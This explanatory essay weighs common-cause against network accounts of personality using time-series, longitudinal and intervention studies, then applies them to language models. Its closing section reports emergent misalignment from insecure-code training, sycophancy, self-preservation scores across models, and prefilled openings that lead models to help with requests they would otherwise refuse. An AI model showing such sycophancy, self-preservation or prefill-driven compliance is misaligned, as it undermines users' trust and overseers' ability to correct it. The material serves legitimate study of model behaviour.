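F is now a person's passing level of extraversion, φ is how much of it carries over to the next report, and s is a new disturbance. Suppose φ is .50, the loadings are .80 for outgoing and .70 for happy, and the specific parts u are unrelated to one another and over time. Someone who fits the two-state model to such data will find an arrow of .21 from outgoing to happy and one of .15 from happy to outgoing, although neither state affects the other. The arrows appear because each state measures F imperfectly, so each adds something to the prediction of F at the next report.

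Measurement error can create false arrows in the same way. Epskamp (2020), in *Psychometric network models from time-series and panel data*, points out that researchers often estimate networks as if they had measured every variable without error, an assumption that may be implausible.

The two explanations can still predict different correlations. In the dynamic factor model, outgoing now and happy at the next report correlate .80 × .50 × .70 = .28, and so do happy now and outgoing at the next report. In the woman's network, the two correlations are .23 and .14 if the leftover parts are unrelated and vary equally. A clear difference between the two directions therefore counts against a single cause that acts on everything at once. But a cause that affects happiness a few hours later than outgoing behaviour would also produce a difference, and Molenaar's 1985 general version of the model allows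 such delays. A network whose arrows are equally strong in both directions may show no difference. The test is stricter with more states. With ten, the simple dynamic factor model has to reproduce 90 lagged correlations between different states with ten loadings and one value of φ.

The data from Mõttus and colleagues allow a rougher check, because participants also reported how much they had exercised. If exercise is related to the extraversion states only through a single, fluctuating level of extraversion, states with higher loadings should be more strongly related to exercise. The odds ratios in the table show how much the odds of reporting more exercise rise when a state is one standard deviation above the person's usual level.

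| State | Loading, group 1 | Loading, group 2 | Odds ratio, group 1 | Odds ratio, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic | .58 | .46 | 1.96 | 2.13 |
| Outgoing | .61 | .68 | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Adventurous | .71 | .50 | 1.53 | 1.45 |
| Happy | .49 | .45 | 1.44 | 1.34 |

In both groups, feeling energetic has only the third-highest loading of the four but the strongest relation to exercise. When the researchers used all the states together to predict exercise, it was also the only one with a clear relation in both groups. A single fluctuating level of extraversion doesn't explain this well. But it isn't good evidence that one influences the other either, because exercising involves being energetic almost by definition.

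The exercise result mentioned earlier comes from the same data, which Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues (2016) analysed in *Discovering Psychological Dynamics*. People felt more energetic in the same report as the exercise and less energetic in the next one. They also felt less outgoing in that next report, but there was no clear change in how adventurous they felt. The researchers estimated the lagged networks separately in the two groups, and the link strengths correlated .82, so the overall pattern replicated well.

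Across people, the link between average exercise and average energy disappeared when Epskamp and colleagues held the other average states constant. A strong link between exercising and feeling adventurous remained.

### The time between reports

The size of a lagged effect depends on the time between reports. Suppose the woman's two equations describe what happens over two hours. If she reports every four hours instead, the arrow from outgoing to happy shrinks from .20 to .14, and if she reports every eight hours, it shrinks to .04. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need over 400 reports at four-hour intervals and more than 5,000 at eight-hour intervals.

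*Multilevel VAR*, which explains how to apply the method to many people at once, lists equally spaced reports among the method's assumptions. Real reports are rarely equally spaced. In the exercise data, the median gap was 7.65 hours in the first group and 3.62 hours in the second. Even in the second group, the middle half of the gaps, counting overnight ones, ranged from about two and a half to ten hours.

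Many influences also act much faster than that. If someone loses their temper and feels guilty a minute later, the anger and the guilt will appear in the same report. The link then appears in the same-moment network, which doesn't show which feeling came first. Asking people more often would help, but frequent prompts are a burden and may affect how people feel.

Unmeasured events cause a different problem. A quarrel at work may make a man irritable at once and sad by the evening, so his irritability will predict his sadness even if one doesn't cause the other. Asking about events helps only with those that researchers think to ask about. Time of day could also explain part of the exercise result, if people tend to exercise in the afternoon and are tired by the evening anyway.

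Short-term effects can also differ from lasting ones. Epskamp and colleagues use the psychologist Ellen Hamaker's example of typing. Someone who types faster than usual makes more mistakes, but people who usually type fast make fewer, because they are more skilled. Hurrying someone for an afternoon should therefore increase their errors, while months of training may make them both faster and more accurate. Epskamp and colleagues consider differences between people's averages a better guide to lasting changes than lagged effects are.

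This is a limitation for the network view. A two-week study doesn't show that the woman's equations hold in the long run. If they did, keeping her 10 points more outgoing would eventually make her about 3.3 points happier. Averages don't show whether this would happen either, because they may reflect skill, upbringing or an underlying trait.

### Links that differ between people

As in an experiment, the average effect may not match the effect in any one person. Researchers therefore use multilevel models, which estimate both an average network and how much people vary around it. Hamaker, Asparouhov and colleagues applied a multilevel model to two samples of over 100 people each, measured for about 100 days. In the model, each person could have their own usual levels of positive and negative emotion and their own effects of one on the other.

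In the exercise study, people varied most in how exercising and feeling energetic were related within the same report. Epskamp and colleagues also simulated data from 50 to 250 people with 25 to 100 reports each. Their method recovered the average lagged and same-moment networks well. It was worse at recovering how each person differed from the average, but improved steeply with more reports per person.

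Lagged networks are difficult to estimate reliably for a single person. *Idiographic Time-Varying Networks of Personality Facets* describes 392 people who completed 31,564 surveys, or about 80 each, on states reflecting facets of the Big Five. With 80 reports, even a simple model is likely to detect a lagged effect only if it is about .3 or larger. Three quarters of the lagged networks and three quarters of the same-moment networks seemed to change within the two to three weeks of the study. Allowing for change improved prediction, but only the same-moment networks were acceptably reliable. Beck and Jackson (2020), in *Consistency and Change in Idiographic Personality*, similarly found that people's same-moment networks were consistent between two periods of experience sampling, while their lagged networks were not.

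These results pose a difficulty for the network view, because the networks that replicate within a person don't show which state leads to which. A person's states go together in a characteristic way, but a common cause could also produce that pattern. Direct influences could still exist even though the lagged networks are unreliable, since weak or very fast influences would be hard to detect with 80 reports.

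### Changes over years

Many questionnaire studies measure people only every year or two. Researchers then test whether people who like parties more than others become more talkative by the next measurement, after controlling for how talkative they were before. Stable differences between people can make the result misleading.

Suppose liking parties and talking correlate .50 both within a year and from one year to the next, and each correlates .70 with itself a year later. These correlations arise if each characteristic consists of a lasting level and unrelated yearly fluctuations, with no influence between the two. The predicted effect of liking parties on later talking is nevertheless

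(.50 − .70 × .50) / (1 − .50²) = .20

Last year's talkativeness is an imperfect measure of a person's lasting level, so knowing how much they like parties helps researchers estimate that level. With three or more measurements, researchers can separate lasting levels from yearly fluctuations. In this example, they would then find that liking parties has no effect on later talkativeness.

The same problem affects a well-known test of mutualism among mental abilities. In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom they tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, and a mutualism model fitted the data better than one with a single general ability. But with only two measurements, lasting differences between people and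 temporary fluctuations could produce some of the apparent influence. The study was also about abilities, so it doesn't show that characteristics of extraversion strengthen one another.

Long-term studies can also test whether the parts of a trait develop together. Mottus and Allerhand think they must if the trait has a single cause, but note that researchers have seldom used this test to identify traits. In 2006, Brent Roberts and colleagues combined 92 samples and found that two parts of extraversion changed differently with age. Social dominance, which includes assertiveness, rose mainly between 20 and 40. Social vitality, which includes sociability, rose in adolescence and fell in old age. A single underlying extraversion can't explain both patterns by itself. Separate causes for each part could, and so could a network in which new roles at work make people more assertive without making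 them more sociable.

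## Evidence from attempts to change personality

Researchers can try to change one characteristic and see what happens to the rest, rather than waiting for people to change. Psychologists have measured personality before and after many kinds of therapy, coaching and medication. All of these treatments are much less specific than an experiment that only makes people like parties more.

### How far traits can move

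*A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) combined 207 studies, mostly of clinical treatments. Over an average of 24 weeks, trait scores changed by 0.37 standard deviations (d = 0.37), enough to lift an average person above about 64 per cent of the original group. The effect was similar in experiments and in studies without a control group, and it persisted at follow-up. Neuroticism changed most, followed by extraversion, and most of the change came in the first weeks of treatment.

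Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn (2024), in *A systematic review of volitional personality change research*, reviewed studies of people trying to change their own traits. On average, interventions raised emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, by 0.33 standard deviations and extraversion by 0.38.

So traits do change, at least in questionnaires. But an average change in a trait score doesn't show which characteristics produced it, or whether some of them changed the others. Small samples make this harder to find out. Roberts notes that the studies in the 2017 review had only 91 participants on average. With 91 people split into two groups, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. Most of the studies would therefore miss a modest effect of one characteristic on another.

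### A coaching app

*Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of the trials discussed here, which tested a smartphone app called PEACH. The trial recruited 1,523 people, who each chose one of the Big Five traits to increase or decrease. For three months, a chatbot gave them information, exercises, feedback and encouragement. A randomly chosen group waited a month before starting.

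People who used the app reported more change than those still waiting to use it. Those who wanted to raise a trait reported an increase of d = 0.52, and those who wanted to lower one reported a decrease of d = −0.58. Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases (d = 0.35), but the decreases they reported (d = −0.22) were not statistically significant. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

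Because the waiting list lasted only a month, the randomised comparison doesn't cover the last two months of coaching. Participants may also have reported changes because they knew what the study hoped to find, which is called a demand effect. They had chosen a goal, a chatbot had encouraged them to pursue it, and the researchers then asked whether they had changed. The observers' ratings make it less likely that demand effects explain all of the reported change, but the participants had recruited the observers, some of whom probably knew about the goal.

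### Trait, facet or item

Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, used the same trial to find out exactly what had changed. They analysed the 552 people who completed the questionnaire again after three months, and concentrated on the three most popular goals. Of these people, 168 wanted less negative emotionality (this questionnaire's name for neuroticism), 140 wanted more conscientiousness and 110 wanted more extraversion. Each trait has three facets of four items each.

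The method, measurement invariance testing, starts from the one-factor model with time added:

answer*ᵢₜ* = k*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ* × F*ₜ* + u*ᵢₜ*

F*ₜ* is now the trait at time *t*, and the new term k*ᵢ*, the intercept, is the average answer to item *i* when the trait is at zero. Researchers then fit a series of stricter and stricter models:

1. The same items measure the trait each time, but the loadings and intercepts may change.
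2. The loadings must stay the same. If this model fits much worse, the relation between the items and the trait has changed.
3. The intercepts must stay the same too. The average answer to an item can then change only if the average level of the trait changes, and the item must change by λ*ᵢ* times as much as the trait.

If the third model fits about as well as the second, a change in the trait is enough to explain the changes in all the items. A clearly worse fit means that something narrower has changed. Olaru and colleagues counted the fit as clearly worse if a fit index that normally runs from 0 to 1 dropped by more than .002. In their simulations, this rule detected 73 per cent of the violations and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the cases without one. They tested each facet using its four items, and each trait using its three facet scores.

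The table shows the self-reported results in standard deviations. The starting gap compares each group with the participants who had chosen a different trait.

| Goal and facet | Starting gap | Change after 3 months | Change after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| More extraversion: sociability | −1.11 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| More extraversion: assertiveness | −0.40 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| More extraversion: energy level | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
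| More conscientiousness: productiveness | −1.23 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| More conscientiousness: organisation | −0.97 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| More conscientiousness: responsibility | −1.14 | −0.09 | 0.19 |
| Less negative emotionality: anxiety | 1.20 | −0.57 | −0.89 |
| Less negative emotionality: depression | 0.49 | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| Less negative emotionality: volatility | 1.20 | −0.36 | −0.39 |

All three traits failed the test. The fit index fell by .018 for extraversion and .013 for conscientiousness, but by only .003 for negative emotionality. In the table, sociability rose by 0.89, while assertiveness rose by 0.12, which was not significant. If their loadings on extraversion were, for example, .80 and .60, extraversion would have had to rise by 0.89/.80, or 1.11, to produce the change in sociability. Assertiveness should then have risen by 0.67.

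Some facets also changed unevenly. People who wanted to be more extraverted agreed more with "Has an assertive personality" but not with the other three assertiveness items. In the negative emotionality group, the depression facet fell because people felt more comfortable with themselves and more optimistic after setbacks, although they didn't feel sad less often. Sociability, whose items ask about being outgoing, talkative, quiet and shy, passed the test, so the characteristics closest to the party example did move together.

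The results fit the common-cause view if the app taught people to be sociable without changing their underlying extraversion. But that would mean three months of working on extraversion didn't change it. It would also be a problem for five-factor theory, which counts gregariousness among the basic tendencies that experience can't change.

The result is at least as hard to reconcile with a network in which the facets of extraversion strongly raise one another. In the earlier three-characteristic network, holding liking for parties one standard deviation higher raised the other two characteristics by 0.56 and 0.48 standard deviations. In this study, sociability was a full standard deviation higher after six months, but the reported p-values make a rise of more than about 0.35 standard deviations in assertiveness or energy unlikely. If sociability influences these facets at all, its effect is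 weaker than in that example or takes longer than six months.

Regression to the mean might explain part of the pattern. People who sign up when they are unusually withdrawn tend to be less withdrawn later anyway, and sociability had the largest starting gap of the three extraversion facets. But responsibility started almost as low as productiveness and hardly changed, and the people on the waiting list did not change towards their goals. Olaru and colleagues suggest instead that people worked on what they cared about. In another study, people who could pick only a few goals preferred sociability to assertiveness and energy. Most people in the extraversion group were men and most were single, so they may have wanted to meet a partner.

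Observers' ratings differed from the participants' self-reports. Observers reported no significant change in sociability but a rise in assertiveness after six months (d = 0.40). This was the only significant result among 18 comparisons (nine facets at two times), and if the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong almost 30 per cent of the time. Most observers knew the participants very well, so they may have been slow to revise their opinions, or they may never have seen the participants with strangers. But the disagreement could also reflect demand effects. The item "Has an assertive personality" names the quality directly, and scores on such an item would rise if people had changed their self-image more than their behaviour.

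How strongly to state these findings is partly a matter of judgement. A 2021 summary of *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* concluded that the app had affected whole traits "with only some exceptions", while the published article stresses "considerable heterogeneity". The table supports the article's reading for extraversion and conscientiousness, but the summary's for negative emotionality, where all three facets fell.

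### Changes nobody aimed for

Olaru and colleagues also looked at people who had chosen other goals. In these comparison groups, seven of the nine facets failed the invariance test over time, which suggests that individual items had changed even though nobody was working on that trait. For example, people became more comfortable with themselves whichever trait they had chosen. This spillover need not mean that a change in one characteristic caused a change in another. Everyone who used the app did exercises in self-reflection, which could have improved self-acceptance directly.

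An earlier two-week study by some of the same researchers found more specific effects. Participants chose to work on either self-discipline or openness to new activities, received text messages aimed at that facet, and changed more on it than on the other. People therefore don't just describe themselves more favourably on everything after coaching. But the two facets belong to different traits, so both views would predict little spillover between them.

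Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, trained emotional stability before extraversion, which makes spillover easier to see. In an eight-week course, 165 younger and older adults spent the first four weeks on stress and emotions and the last four mainly on social skills. The researchers expected extraversion to rise mostly in the second half, but about two-thirds of the gain came in the first half, before the course turned to extraversion (0.16 points on the questionnaire's five-point scale, compared with 0.07 in the second half).

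The simplest of three possible explanations is that participants were, in effect, practising extraversion from the start of the course. From the first week, they met in small groups of five to twelve, and each had a training partner. Their daily tasks over the eight weeks included planned social interactions. A network theorist could instead say that calmer people find company easier, and a common-cause theorist could point to something broader than either trait, such as general well-being.

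The weekly reports also provide little evidence that outgoing behaviour turned into a more outgoing personality. People whose weekly emotional stability rose more also gained more on the emotional stability questionnaire. Küchler and colleagues found no such relation for extraversion, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

They tried to get around demand effects with the Implicit Association Test, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire because it measures how quickly people sort words such as "talkative" together with words for themselves. On this test, extraversion rose in the first half of the course, but emotional stability, which had risen most in the questionnaires, didn't change. Part of the questionnaire change may have been only a change in how people described themselves, or automatic associations may respond more slowly. The analysis had no untreated comparison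 group, so practice at the test could account for some of the rise in extraversion.

In this course, unlike in the app trial, the facets of each trait changed in proportion to their loadings. A change in an underlying trait would produce this pattern, but so would a course that exercised every facet of the trait.

In a 15-week study that Olaru and colleagues cite, Nathan Hudson and colleagues (2019) offered people weekly challenges, which were small tasks in line with the trait they wanted. The number of challenges people completed predicted how much their traits changed, while merely accepting challenges did not. This is evidence that good intentions aren't enough. But people decided for themselves how many challenges to complete, so motivated people may have both practised more and changed more. Someone who was already becoming more outgoing would also have found it easier to introduce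 herself to a stranger. To test whether practising a behaviour changes the trait, an experiment would have to assign the number of challenges at random.

### Antidepressants and neuroticism

Five-factor theory allows medication to change a trait through the brain, so drug trials should be a good place to find evidence for the common-cause view. In *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), Tang and colleagues randomly assigned 240 depressed patients to the antidepressant paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. Patients on placebo became much less depressed, by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism fell by only 0.18 and their extraversion rose by only 0.08. Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion, as placebo patients whose depression had improved by the same amount.

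The placebo result is more informative. If the symptoms of depression and the characteristics of neuroticism strongly reinforced each other, a large fall in depression should have lowered neuroticism too, but neuroticism hardly fell, at least within the trial. The paroxetine result suggests that the drug affects personality separately from depression. But the drug changes both neuroticism and extraversion, so it doesn't act through one trait alone and is as fat-handed an intervention as a training course.

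Tang and colleagues' comparison also has a weakness, because it matches patients by how much their depression improved, and improvement is a result of the treatment. Patients who improved equally on paroxetine and on placebo may differ in other ways, so matching them loses part of the benefit of randomisation. The finding also hasn't appeared in every study. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* reports that a related drug had no major direct effect on neuroticism in healthy relatives of depressed patients, but those relatives weren't very neurotic to begin with, so there was little to reduce.

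More recent drug research shows even broader changes. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (2023), depressed patients who received psilocybin, a psychedelic, became less neurotic, introverted, disagreeable and impulsive, and more open. Patients on escitalopram changed in the same directions on all of these except introversion. No single one of the five traits can explain so many changes. Recovery from depression might explain them, either by changing the characteristics themselves or only by making people describe themselves more kindly.

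### Treating insomnia and measuring depression

Clinical psychologists have done the most to trace how a change in one symptom leads to changes in others. Insomnia and depression often occur together, and network theorists suspect that poor sleep causes tiredness, which causes poor concentration and low mood. If so, a treatment aimed at sleep should relieve depression too.

Blanken, Van Der Zweerde and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing Network Intervention Analysis to Investigate Sequential, Symptom-Specific Treatment Effects*, developed a method to test this. They add the treatment to the network as a node, coded 1 for people who received it and 0 for the control group. If an edge between the treatment and a symptom remains when all other symptoms are held constant, it counts as a direct effect. If a symptom improves but has no such edge, the improvement counts as indirect. Repeating the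 analysis during treatment shows the order in which symptoms respond.

They applied it to cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, which changes people's sleeping habits and their beliefs about sleep. According to the summary in *Network characteristics of the youth's insomnia and emotional symptoms*, trouble falling and staying asleep improved first, dissatisfaction with sleep improved after about four weeks, and the other symptoms improved indirectly. *Symptom specific effectiveness of an internet based intervention* (2019) used the same approach for an online depression programme. Seven symptoms improved more than in the control group, four of them directly (guilt, concentration, tiredness and sleep) and three indirectly.

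This is the pattern a network predicts, and random assignment makes it much stronger evidence than an ordinary questionnaire network. But researchers randomise only who gets the treatment, not who sleeps better, so the step from sleep to mood is still a correlation.

A common cause can produce the same diagram. Suppose a treatment reduces general distress, which affects both sleep and mood, while sleep has no effect on mood. Treatment might then correlate .32 with better sleep and .20 with better mood, and sleep and mood might correlate .40 with each other. With sleep held constant, the partial correlation between treatment and mood is only .08. In a trial of 200 people, that is too small to distinguish from zero, and a method that removes weak edges would probably drop it. The edge between treatment and sleep, at .27, would stay. The diagram would wrongly suggest that the treatment improved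 mood by improving sleep.

The treatment also acts on several symptoms directly. *Does online insomnia treatment reduce depressive symptoms?* points out that the treatment encourages exercise and a regular routine, teaches relaxation and challenges unhelpful thoughts, all of which are also part of treating depression.

A larger trial from 2025, *Effectiveness of app-based cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia*, compared this therapy with health education in about 700 young people who had insomnia and mild depressive symptoms. The groups didn't differ in depression after two sessions. After four, the therapy group did better on both insomnia (d = 0.66) and depression (d = 0.50), and the depression result was the same without the sleep item. So the treatment reduced depressive symptoms other than poor sleep. But both improvements were present by the fourth session, so these results don't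 show that sleep improved first.

This trial shows how personality studies without a control group could overstate the effect of an intervention. The therapy group's average depression score fell from 12.1 to 5.1, but the control group's also fell, from 12.1 to 6.2. Without the control group, the researchers would have credited the therapy with the full drop of 7.0 points, when it accounted for only about one point.

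### What a clean test would need

A better test would try to change something narrow, such as liking parties, and give the comparison group an equally engaging programme for something unrelated, such as keeping a tidy desk. Both groups would then get the same attention and have the same reasons to report progress.

The trial would also need several ways of making people like parties, a third group that practises talking instead, and frequent measurements for months. Before the trial begins, the researchers would name the characteristics they expect to change. To reduce demand effects, they could record how much people talk at work or with family, where nobody has coached them, and collect ratings from new acquaintances who don't know about the training.

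Such a trial would have to be large. To detect a spillover of 0.28 standard deviations, each group would need 200 participants at the end. If only 36 per cent stayed to the end, as in the app trial, researchers would have to recruit more than 550 for each group.

Random assignment creates another problem, because people change more when they want to, and few people will spend three months on a goal someone else picked. Researchers could instead recruit people who want to change two characteristics and randomly decide which one they train first. Küchler and colleagues' course came close to this design, but every group began with emotional stability. If half the groups had begun with social skills, the researchers could have checked whether emotional stability also rose before those groups started training it.

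## How the two views apply to language models

Experiments are easier with language models than with people, because researchers can copy a model, train one copy and compare it with the original. But it is less obvious what an underlying trait would be in a model, or how one of a model's behaviours could influence another.

### The persona selection model

The common-cause view has a counterpart in an account by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a chatbot's behaviour comes largely from a character the language model has learned to simulate.

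Marks and colleagues start their argument from how developers build chatbots. During pre-training, a model learns to predict how books, news articles and forum discussions continue. Predicting what someone in a story will say next requires some representation of that person's beliefs, aims and temperament, so the model learns to simulate many characters, or personas. During post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". Marks and colleagues argue that this training mostly narrows down which character the Assistant is.

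Each training example serves as evidence about the character:

P(persona | answer) ∝ P(persona) × P(answer | persona)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model starts with a probability of 98 per cent that the Assistant is conscientious and 2 per cent that it is malicious. A conscientious programmer slips a security flaw into code 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one 50 per cent of the time. Training on one example of flawed code then raises the probability of the malicious character from 2 to about 51 per cent. If malicious characters give harmful medical advice 60 per cent of the time and conscientious ones 1 per cent, the chance of harmful medical advice rises from 2 to 31 per cent, although the example had nothing to do with medicine. Real training changes the probabilities in smaller steps, but this is how the account explains emergent misalignment.

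In the one-factor model of human personality, training a single characteristic changes nothing else. But in the persona selection model, training a single behaviour changes the character the language model plays, so other behaviours should change too. A network would also produce this spillover, so spillover alone can't show whether a language model's traits have a common cause or form a network.

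A better test is to train the same behaviour in a context that implies something different about the character. If the user asks for insecure code, a conscientious programmer might write it as readily as a malicious one, and the probabilities in the example would stay at 98 and 2 per cent. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on such requests do not become broadly misaligned, even though the code is the same. A network theorist could reply that writing bad code on request and writing it unasked are different behaviours with different links. That may be true, but the persona account predicts the difference, while a network would need extra links to explain it.

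Other results fit the account. A model trained to use archaic bird names sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. Another model, trained only on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) adds evidence from inside models, linking a "toxic persona" feature to emergent misalignment.

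The account doesn't explain why characteristics go together in people. If going to parties makes people talkative, stories and forum posts will describe many talkative party-goers, and a model can learn that talkativeness and party-going belong to one kind of character. Characteristics that form a network in people could therefore have a common cause in a language model.

### How much the persona explains

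Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. In their account, post-training leaves a range of possible characters, and the conversation so far affects which one appears, so the Assistant need not be one consistent character. They also describe several possible relations between the character and the model. For example, the model might only run the simulation, as an operating system runs a program, or it might have goals of its own and play the character to serve them.

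Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose among characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could switch to a new character whenever the user seemed bored. None of the characters would need to want the user's attention, so understanding each of them would not fully explain the chatbot's behaviour.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the puzzle 88 per cent of the time, and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pre-trained model typically gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent. The Assistant's traits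 may have affected the user's words, or the model itself may have acquired the preference. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter.

The account is also hard to refute. Models sometimes make mistakes that no human character would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is then simulating the character badly. This is plausible for arithmetic, but the same explanation could cover almost any behaviour that doesn't fit the account. They leave a precise definition of "persona" to future work.

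In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to represent characters. They had four models answer a moral questionnaire in the roles of 100 personas. GPT-4o gave the most extreme answers on the scale 19 per cent of the time before training, 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same persona also became less consistent, on average by 60 per cent after secure code and 75 per cent after insecure code. Much of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning in general. Still, many behaviours could change together because the model has become worse at representing characters in general, and not only because it has switched to a worse character.

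### Routes from one behaviour to another

The network view requires a way for one behaviour to influence another. Enjoying a party today may make a person more talkative next month, but using a language model normally leaves its parameters unchanged. Unless the system stores notes between conversations, one behaviour can directly influence another only within a conversation or through training.

Within a conversation, a model's earlier behavior can influence its later behavior, because the model writes its response piece by piece and everything written so far, including its own words, is input for the next piece. If someone else writes the opening of a response, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you", the model often goes on to help with a request it would otherwise have refused. This is good evidence that the opening influences what follows, because someone changed the text directly. It shows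 that compliance leads to more compliance, but not that one characteristic leads to a different one.

Earlier text doesn't always determine what a model writes later, either. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, told the user that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards specific behaviours, then gave them tasks that measured those behaviours. The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation in some runs and in separate conversations in others. Starting a new conversation cuts the link between the two, like the loud music in the party example. The correlation should then disappear if the questionnaire answers influence the behaviour, but remain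 if both have a common cause outside the conversation.

Within the same conversation, stated intentions correlated .47 with sycophancy, measured by whether a model gave up its view on a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. This correlation largely disappeared across separate conversations, but stated intentions remained related to implicit bias and to honesty, measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. The separate conversations shared a system prompt and other settings, however, so these could be the common cause rather than anything lasting in the model.

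The sycophancy result is also weaker evidence for a network than it looks, because the questions could have shaped both the model's answers and its later behaviour. Starting a new conversation removes the questions as well as the answers, and Kocielnik and colleagues note that models tend to adopt a policy they have only been asked to evaluate. A cleaner experiment would keep the questions and replace only the model's answers. The same method could test links between behaviours. For example, researchers could insert a lie into a model's earlier response and measure whether the model then flatters the user more.

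Even a positive result would not rule out a common cause. In the persona selection model, earlier text is evidence about the character, so a lie could lead to flattery by making a dishonest character more likely. To distinguish this from a direct link, researchers could compare a lie with other behaviour that is equally typical of dishonest characters. If only the character matters, both should increase flattery equally.

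One characteristic could also change another more slowly, through training. In reinforcement learning, scorers can reward only the behaviour a model shows. A model that asks more questions gets more chances to be rewarded for using the answers, so the first habit could help develop the second. Text about earlier chatbots also enters the pre-training data of later ones, and Marks and colleagues think it influences the characters those models play. Both routes are plausible, but there is little direct evidence that one characteristic changes another through either of them.

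### What counts as an individual

Personality research compares people, but studies of language models compare several kinds of individual, and a correlation means something different for each.

| Individuals | Why they differ | What a correlation between two behaviours may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Models from various developers | Data, size, training methods and priorities | Developers who achieve one behaviour also tend to achieve the other |
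| Fine-tuned copies of one model | Extra training chosen by researchers | Training that changes one behaviour also changes the other |
| Personas played by one model | The role described in the prompt | The model has learned that the two go together in people |
| Runs of one model under different settings | Wording, randomness and chance | The same wording or setting affects both |

These correlations can differ, just as exercise and energy can be related differently between people and within a person. For example, Hunter and colleagues found their three factors in altered copies of a model, so the factors may not describe the differences between companies' models.

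Counting each run as a separate individual also makes a sample look larger than it is. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models the same questionnaire 30 times each, but weighted the answers so that they counted as 25 individuals rather than 750.

### One factor across models

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), the most extensive of these studies of behaviour across models, found a strong general factor. It tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, including honesty, privacy protection and acceptance of correction. Its 904 scenarios pressured models to behave badly. In one, a user claims experience with startups to make the model withdraw a sound criticism of a business plan. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 for exemplary behaviour. In a sample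 of 50 scenarios, Claude's scores correlated at .84 with the average human scores.

The correlations between behaviours averaged .54, and 95.3 per cent of them were positive. The first principal component accounted for 60.2 per cent of the variation and the second for only 7.8 per cent. A comparison with random data supported keeping one component.

Self-preservation was the exception, with a loading of −.113 on the first component. Petrova and Burden conclude that generally well-behaved models show less self-preservation. But if they scored self-preservation like the other behaviours, with high scores for good conduct, a negative loading would mean that these models show more of it. With 24 models, a loading this small is also indistinguishable from zero, so self-preservation seems unrelated to the general factor.

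The general factor might simply reflect how capable a model is. Petrova and Burden compared it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. For the 19 models with an index score, the correlation was .72, so capability accounts for about 52 per cent of the variation in the factor. If capability is related to the behaviours only through the general factor, holding capability constant would lower a typical correlation between two behaviours from .54 to about .36. Capability therefore explains a good part of the pattern but probably not all of it. But the estimate is imprecise, because with 19 models the true correlation between the factor and the index could plausibly be anywhere from .40 to .88.

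Differences between developers are a bigger problem for a causal interpretation. They account for about 85 per cent of the variation in models' overall published scores across the nine developers, whereas grouping the models at random would account for about 35 per cent. All three Anthropic models scored at least 4.33, and all three Mistral models scored 3.16 or less. A company that invests heavily in safety may train honesty, privacy protection and resistance to manipulation separately, and do all three well. These behaviours would then correlate across companies even if training one of them never changed another, because their common cause, the company's investment in safety, would be outside the model.

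Including several models from the same developer also reduces the amount of independent evidence. With 24 independent models, a correlation of .54 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about .18 to .77. If each developer's models were near copies of one another, there would be only nine independent cases, and the interval would run from −.19 to .89. The actual amount of independent evidence is somewhere between these extremes. Even different developers train on much of the same public text, which could give their models similar characteristics without one behaviour affecting another.

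Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers' similar training methods could explain their result. They also suggest that training one property may improve others, but their data don't show this because they only compared finished models.

Refusals of harmful requests show a similar pattern. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models on 3,150 prompts in ten languages, covering 18 kinds of harm. The first factor was 7.37 times as large as the second, and they conclude that models refuse different kinds of harmful request through a shared mechanism. On a second set of prompts, the ratio was 3.31, just above their threshold of 3, and they call that result borderline.

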